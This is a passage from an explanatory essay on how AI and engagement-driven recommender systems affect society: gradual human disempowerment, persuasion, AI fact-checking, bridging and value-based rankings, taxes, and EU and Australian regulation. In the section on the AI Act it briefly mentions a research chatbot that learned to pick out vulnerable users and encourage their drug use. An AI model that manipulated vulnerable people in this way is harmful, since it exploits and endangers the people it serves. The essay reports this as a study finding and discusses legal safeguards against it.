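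If AI can do most of the work, this dependence fades. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A firm with AI staff does not have to worry about a strike. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, as engagement ranking sometimes does, AI can pursue that reward more effectively. The institutions also affect one another, because companies that grow rich from automation can spend money to change laws and public opinion. The researchers fear that people could permanently lose the ability to influence the systems they live under, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

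The process could look like prosperity for a long time. In a milder version, people grow richer through investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks.

Private gain can erode institutions' need for people, as it can erode shared attention, norms and trust. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages and reduces that need only slightly, and a firm that refuses may lose to one that doesn't. Unlike the damage from spam, the damage from many firms doing this is still a prediction.

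The argument depends on two uncertain steps. AI would have to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including new kinds, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. Deliberate control would also have to fail once states no longer depended on people's labour. Democracies spend heavily on retired people even though most no longer work, which suggests that control might not fail. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that no state has yet governed a population whose labour it didn't need. An early warning of such a failure might be governments becoming less responsive to voters where taxes on wages had become a small part of government revenue.

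Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that some of the damage could come much sooner, because AI can overwhelm the offices that read people's complaints and comments even if it doesn't replace anyone.

### Limited attention, distrust and AI that checks

People's limited attention restrains mass persuasion. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. If a campaign got 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot for that long, the effects measured in those experiments would move average opinion across the electorate by about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points several months later. A small shift could still decide a close election, especially if the campaign chose those voters well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) accept that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. But limited attention protects people less from an assistant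 they already consult every day, and it hardly affects the argument about disempowerment, which doesn't rely on persuading anyone.

People can also discount sources they distrust, but so far they don't seem to do this enough to protect themselves. The book experiment's labels barely helped, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Stronger distrust would protect listeners, but honest speakers would also lose their audience, as the example of the ten strangers shows. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some manipulators may even welcome exposure, because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

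The most hopeful reply is that AI can check claims. Researchers in the 2025 persuasion study used it to assess 466,769 claims, far more than professional fact-checkers could have handled. On a sample that professionals also rated, the AI's accuracy scores and theirs had a correlation of 0.84. Forethought imagines tools that trace a claim to its source, flag manipulative language or show a speaker's record of accuracy. Such tools could reward honesty, because a false claim would damage its author's reputation. They could also read the thousand near-identical comments that now take up officials' time.

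Forethought expects both good and bad information to be self-reinforcing, since people with reliable tools are better at choosing reliable tools. It thinks AI could make public understanding much better or much worse, and worries that people and institutions will adapt too slowly to correct a bad start. Most of the tools it describes are still proposals, so there is little evidence yet that people would use them.

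Whoever operates a checker can also influence what its users see. Someone who lets an assistant filter her news and summarise her messages may see less spam and fewer lies, but she can no longer easily notice what it leaves out. If advertising pays for the assistant, she is relying on one company with an interest in her choices to protect her from others with the same interest.

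## Changing the incentive: other rankings, taxes and law

An ad-funded assistant creates the same conflict of interest as an ad-funded feed, because the company earns more when people use it more. Researchers and governments have proposed changing the software's goal, taxing companies that pursue the old one, and restricting that pursuit by law. Changing the goal is technically the easiest, since a company that can predict clicks can also predict other things.

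### Ranking by stated preferences and values

To rank by stated preferences, a platform asks some users whether they want to see particular posts, trains a model on their answers, and puts the posts it predicts each user most wants to see at the top. This ranking follows each person's wishes for her own feed, so it can leave in attacks that she doesn't mind reading. The feed that Milli and colleagues built this way was less hostile overall than Twitter's, but it contained about as many attacks on the reader's opponents as Twitter's did.

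Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask people about their values instead of about individual posts. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and power. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a user sets caring to 1, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about helping a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A post about a charity auction, rated 4 for caring and 2 for power, scores 4 − 2 = 2. A boast about running a company, rated 4 for power, scores −4.

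The researchers tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first trial, 141 American users of X each compared four pairs of feeds drawn from their own "For You" posts. One feed in each pair kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by a value the person held strongly. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

In the second trial, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several, 62%. Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had a correlation of 0.06 with X's order, so the two rankings put any two posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

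Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values people want to see. That may be true, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it, because the value score ignores a post's topic and whether a friend wrote it. The trials tested whether people recognised their feeds, not whether they would be happier with them after a month.

A value ranking could fail more seriously, because an angry post about injustice may strongly express the value of equality. A user who asks for more equality could then get more outrage, and writers who learned the scoring rule would have a reason to phrase their attacks in moral terms. The user also chooses the weights for herself, so the score does not protect other people her feed affects.

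### Ranking by agreement between opponents

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The software first uses past ratings to find groups that tend to disagree, and then rewards posts that do well in all of them. One simple rule is to score each post by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose five left-wing and five right-wing people rate four posts:

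| Post | Left-wing approvals | Right-wing approvals | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a kitten | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 | 80% |
| Insult to right-wing voters | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 | 20% |
| Report on flood repairs | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 | 40% |
| True report of a right-wing politician's fraud | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 | 0% |

Ranking by total approvals puts the insult above the flood report, and bridging reverses that order. Bridging therefore gives writers who want a large audience a reason not to insult half of it, an advantage over rankings that serve each user separately.

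But bridging also ranks the true report of fraud last, below the insult. Approval across groups is a poor test of truth when one group doesn't want to hear the truth. The kitten post ranks first by a wide margin, so a feed that used only bridging might be pleasant but tell people very little. A platform could reduce both problems by using bridging only to choose between posts on the same subject, or by combining it with a measure of accuracy.

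Fake accounts are another weakness. If five accounts posing as right-wing raters approve the insult, its right-wing approval rises from one in five to six in ten, and it overtakes the flood report. Whoever runs the accounts would first have to give each one a convincing history of right-wing ratings, and AI makes that easier.

There is little field evidence for bridging alone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge included a bridging ranking, but its effect on polarization was not statistically significant by itself.

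Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, instead propose a recommender that uses the user's social network, including people up to a chosen number of connections away. In their model, including more distant connections reduces the number of opinion clusters but also makes users less satisfied. They define satisfaction as how closely the items match the user's opinions, which assumes that people dislike variety. It is unclear whether real users would mind as much.

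### Letting users switch the ranking off

A chronological option gives people a choice without anyone having to define what a good post is. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Regulators complained that platforms had made the option too hard to use, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia proposes to let users switch off social media algorithms* (2026).

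Few people may turn off recommendations, even if doing so is easy. Head Topics' *Australia Mandates Social Media Opt-Out From Algorithms* mentions a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which one in five said they would turn them off. Some of the rest probably like the ranked feed, while others may never change a default setting.

Low uptake matters more for collective harm than for individual harm. In the earlier invented example, ranking raised hostility from 20 points to 25, with 1 point coming from a person's own feed and 4 from everyone else's. If a fifth of users switched off the ranking and the indirect effect shrank in proportion, average hostility would fall only to 24. Hostility among those who opted out would still be 23.2, because most of the harm reaches them through other people.

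The 2020 Facebook trial suggests that a chronological feed may not be much better either. Letting users choose among several rankings, including a bridging one, would give them more options than just turning algorithmic ranking on or off.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Platforms can also keep the ranking's goal and add messages that encourage healthier habits. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large experiment of this kind on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It did this for randomly chosen users and compared them with a control group.

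During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that got the reminders, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender information it lacked, because it had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to measure how much they liked them. Suppose a recommender changes its estimate of a user's taste only after she has seen at least 20 videos of some type in a week. If it normally shows her three celebrity videos a week, its estimate never changes to reflect that she loves them. A campaign that shows her five a night reaches the threshold in four nights, and the recommender keeps showing her celebrity videos after the reminders stop. The same thing happened in the ten-step example, where one random showing of item X could start a lasting change.

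Users' responses and the later changes in their feeds fit this explanation, though the experiment randomised only the campaign, not the recommender's learning. The result doesn't show that users were worse off overall, since some of the extra viewing may have come from better recommendations. But the extra viewing clearly defeated the campaign's purpose, which was to reduce late-night use.

A company that wants people to sleep could use a plain pause screen and keep reactions to it out of the training data. It should also measure use for weeks afterwards, because this campaign would have looked successful in a test that counted only how many people watched the reminders.

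### Users who coordinate their ratings

Users can also try to change a ranking from outside. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some organised campaigns ask supporters to like posts by groups they believe the algorithm suppresses.

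Fedorova and colleagues model when this works. A platform sees only some of its users' ratings, so it looks for broad patterns and ignores weak ones. If a small group's tastes form a weak pattern, the platform misses them and recommends popular items to that group too.

In a simplified version, 100 mainstream users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and four other users do the reverse. The strength of each pattern (its singular value in the ratings matrix) is the square root of the number of users who share it, so 10 for the mainstream and 2 for the minority. If the platform ignores patterns weaker than 3, it loses the information that the four users want the niche book.

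Now suppose 50 mainstream users also give the niche book a rating of 0.5. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.1, so the platform can recover everyone's ratings. It then recommends the niche book to the four people who want it and the popular book to everyone else, including the 50 who helped.

The campaign can also backfire if the false ratings are too high or too many users take part. If the 50 rated the niche book above 1, the platform would recommend it to them as well. If all 100 mainstream users gave it 0.5, liking it would look like part of mainstream taste, and the strength of the second pattern would fall to about 1.8. Fedorova and colleagues provide a method for choosing the size of the false rating, but participants must share information and act together to use it, which is hard in a loose online movement.

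They also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80% of the users who mainly read popular books promoted ten niche titles. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of users.

Surprisingly, the platform gains too. Its recommendations improve and the extra ratings count as engagement, so these campaigns do not threaten its business. They can correct a ranking that has missed what a minority likes, but the ranking still aims for engagement. Bots can use the same method to promote a product or lower a rival's ranking.

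### Why a company may refuse a better ranking

Suppose engagement-based ranking earns a platform $100 a year per user and does $30 of harm to other people. Another ranking would earn $94 and do $10 of harm. Switching would save other people $20 and cost the platform $6, but the platform doesn't receive the $20, so it keeps the first ranking.

Competition can make the company more reluctant to switch. Suppose $4 of the lost $6 comes from users who spend more time on rival platforms, which is plausible given how much time moved to other social media when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. If every platform switched together, each would lose only about $2, so a company could sincerely support an industry-wide rule and still refuse to switch first.

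The company may also not know that a better ranking exists, or may doubt the estimate of the harm. In some cases a company loses nothing by switching to a better ranking, as Facebook's data scientists found when Facebook stopped boosting posts for drawing angry reactions.

### What a tax would change

A flat tax on advertising revenue doesn't change the company's choice, because engagement-based ranking still leaves it with more money at any tax rate below 100%. At 30%, for example, the company keeps $70 with engagement-based ranking and $65.80 with the alternative. Taxing bigger companies at a higher rate doesn't change the choice either, as long as they keep part of each extra dollar.

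An advertising tax can work if the company has another way to earn money. If it could earn $75 per user by selling subscriptions to a service with the better ranking, it would switch once the tax passed 25%. But people who couldn't afford the subscription would lose a free service. A subscription service also has to attract users, so it might keep some of the same features.

A tax on time spent would affect the ranking directly. If people spend 100 hours a year with engagement-based ranking and 90 with the alternative, the company switches when the tax exceeds 60 cents an hour. But the tax would be the same for an hour of learning the guitar as for an hour of insults, and it would not discourage a ranking that did the same harm in less time.

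The most accurate tax would be on the harm itself. In this example, a tax of 30 cents per dollar of harm would be enough to make the company switch, so the tax would still work if the government's estimate of the harm were far too low. But the government would have to estimate the harm from each ranking, and there is no agreed unit for damage to norms or trust. A company would also learn to reduce whatever the government measured.

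A charge on users could help them escape a collective trap. On average, TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment valued four weeks of their accounts at $55 if others stayed and $39 if others were asked to leave. Without a charge, the average user would therefore stay even if the others left. With a charge of $45, the average user would leave if the others did, so users could keep a promise to quit together. But $45 is a very high price, and it would be hardest on poorer people and those who find the app useful.

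The best argument for taxes is that officials don't have to judge individual posts, and companies can look for the cheapest way to reduce what is taxed. Taxes also raise money, which a government could spend on public media or return to users. But companies may pass the cost on to advertisers and their customers, and a broad advertising tax would also hit newspapers that have done nothing wrong. Foreign governments may object too. In PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026), a White House spokesperson says President Trump has warned trading partners against imposing digital services taxes and fines on American technology companies.

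A flat advertising tax is therefore a poor way to change a feed, though it is reasonable for raising money. A design rule that applies to every platform is probably easier to enforce than a tax on harm, although it gives companies less freedom to find a better solution.

### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone furthest with rules of this kind. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to civic discourse, elections and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing the interface or the recommender system. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

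In February 2026 the European Commission made its first preliminary finding on addictive design, against TikTok. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

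Next, in July, the Commission made a preliminary finding about similar features on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, as Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports. In November it challenged TikTok's "For You" feed itself in a preliminary finding, which Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) covers.

Preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can answer, and final decisions may be slow. In the Commission's case against X, more than a year passed between the preliminary findings and the ruling (Jacobs, *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*). *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) also points out that the DSA leaves "systemic risk" open-ended and that "addictive design" has no precise definition. This lets regulators deal with new designs, but companies can't easily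 tell in advance what is illegal.

The remedies could also backfire. If TikTok introduced breaks by promoting videos that tell people to stop watching, it might get the same result as Luo and colleagues. The Commission could reduce this risk by requiring a randomised test with several weeks of follow-up.

### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that learned to pick out vulnerable users and encourage their drug use, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could fall under this ban. An ordinary feed that shows people slightly more angry posts probably wouldn't, because regulators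 would have to prove both the manipulation and significant harm.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. It would ban many manipulative interfaces and let users turn off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before it becomes law.

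One clause of the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law could then clearly apply to a feed design that tricks someone into scrolling for another hour, even if she buys nothing.

Critics mostly object that the proposal relies on users to opt out. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak called offering only an opt-out a "historic mistake" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). The Social Democrats in the Parliament want non-personalised recommendations to be the default and addictive features to stay off until users agree to them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, similarly argues that the proposal leaves too much to users.

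*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies made the opposite complaint in the public consultation, saying that existing EU law already covers these harms. They have a point about overlap, since the DSA already covers addictive design on the largest platforms. But Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough, and smaller services can copy the same designs without the systemic-risk duties.

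### Australia's opt-out and American lawsuits

Australia published a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill on 8 September 2026. Platforms would have to show users a pop-up asking whether they want recommended content or only posts from accounts they follow. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to A$109 million. Most of the experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred the unranked feed as the default.

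The pop-up improves on a setting that few people can find, because it makes everyone decide. But the communications minister, Anika Wells, expects that "lots of people will want to choose the algorithm". Khaleej Times reported in September that the government expected to introduce the bill to Parliament by the end of the year. Head Topics says Australia has since approved it, but that page is a brief summary of another outlet's article, and the approval needs official confirmation.

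The United States has no comparable national law on feeds, so much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, plaintiffs argue that design features such as endless scrolling are harmful regardless of content. US states have sued TikTok for allegedly harming children's mental health through addictive features, according to Computer Weekly. Head Topics describes a Los Angeles trial in which technology companies were accused of using unpredictable rewards to build "addiction machines". Kommerskollegium thinks such cases increasingly restrain companies after the fact, but finds the process slow and fragmented.

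These cases can win damages for people who were harmed and may frighten companies into changing their products. They are much less suited to harm that affects many people slightly.

### Does the law miss cumulative harm?

Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, claims that European law misses many of AI's effects because it is built around harm to identifiable individuals. For example, suppose a design raises the share of teenagers with a serious sleep problem from 10% to 15%. Among a million teenage users, it causes 50,000 extra cases. But 150,000 of them have the problem in total, so without further evidence the chance that the design caused any one case is only a third.

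Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's harm. All 150,000 people could fail that test, even though the design harmed 50,000 of them. Real plaintiffs can offer evidence beyond averages, such as medical records or a company's internal research, but causation gets harder to prove as the effect gets smaller. Damage to a shared norm is even harder to prove, because there may be no diagnosis to count.

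Not all the laws work like this, however:

| EU law | What the authorities must show | Does cumulative harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety law | A concrete risk to physical or mental health that they can trace to the product | Rarely |
| Consumer law, including the proposed Digital Fairness Act | A practice that distorts consumers' decisions | Mainly harm to consumers |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation, and significant harm to a person or group | Partly |
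| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Yes, on very large services |

The AI Act is broader than the agency's description suggests. Article 5 covers harm to someone other than the person manipulated, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. This could protect Julia, the friend who received guarded replies because of an email helper, but one guarded reply is hardly significant harm, so she would probably have no case.

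The DSA is the clearest exception to the agency's claim. It requires no individual victim and explicitly protects civic discourse. Kommerskollegium accepts this, but says the law lacks enforceable thresholds for acting on gradual damage. The cases so far support that criticism. The Commission's findings on addictive design concentrate on the health of users, especially children, rather than on how feeds affect other people or shared norms.

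The estimate behind the Digital Fairness Act similarly leaves out effects on people who never used the product, because it measures only consumers' losses. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission calculates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including lost time. The estimate does add up many small losses, which an individual lawsuit can't easily do.

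The agency's claim is therefore right about most of the law and about enforcement so far, but too strong about what the DSA allows. Kommerskollegium wants the DSA's systemic-risk duties to cover behavioural influence explicitly, and regulators to have better access to data, but it doesn't ask for new legislation. It compares its proposal with chemical regulation, which began with individual hazardous substances and later added rules for people's combined exposure to many of them.

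### Proving the cause and protecting speech

Even a regulator that doesn't have to identify an individual victim has to show that a design contributes to the harm. Companies can point to field experiments in which changing the feed had no detectable effect on attitudes. Regulators can answer that these experiments miss harm that spreads through other people, but this argument doesn't prove that such harm exists.

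A regulator could settle some of these disputes by requiring a platform to introduce a new ranking in randomly chosen regions first, which would measure more of the indirect effects. The results would be much stronger evidence than a company's own risk assessment.

When a harm is too urgent to wait for such evidence, it matters how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. Turning autoplay off by default does little harm if it proves unnecessary, since anyone can turn it back on. Ordering a platform to demote a category of political speech could do lasting damage even if the order is later withdrawn.

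Free expression also limits what governments should do. Choosing which posts to show is similar to an editor choosing stories, so a law that dictates the order can interfere with the platform's speech as well as its users'. A government that can demote "harmful outrage" may apply that label to anger at the government. Kommerskollegium notes that China can intervene quickly against the social effects of algorithms, but does so through central state control that is incompatible with democracy and due process.

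This objection is much weaker against some rules than others. A ban on autoplay or a requirement to offer a chronological feed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A government order to use bridging would be more troubling, since it would push down unpopular views along with insults, even if no official chose the posts. Australia's bill has both kinds of rule. Its opt-out leaves the choice to each user, while other parts would let the regulator order companies to remove harmful content quickly. Free-speech advocates have warned that the bill could lead to censorship.
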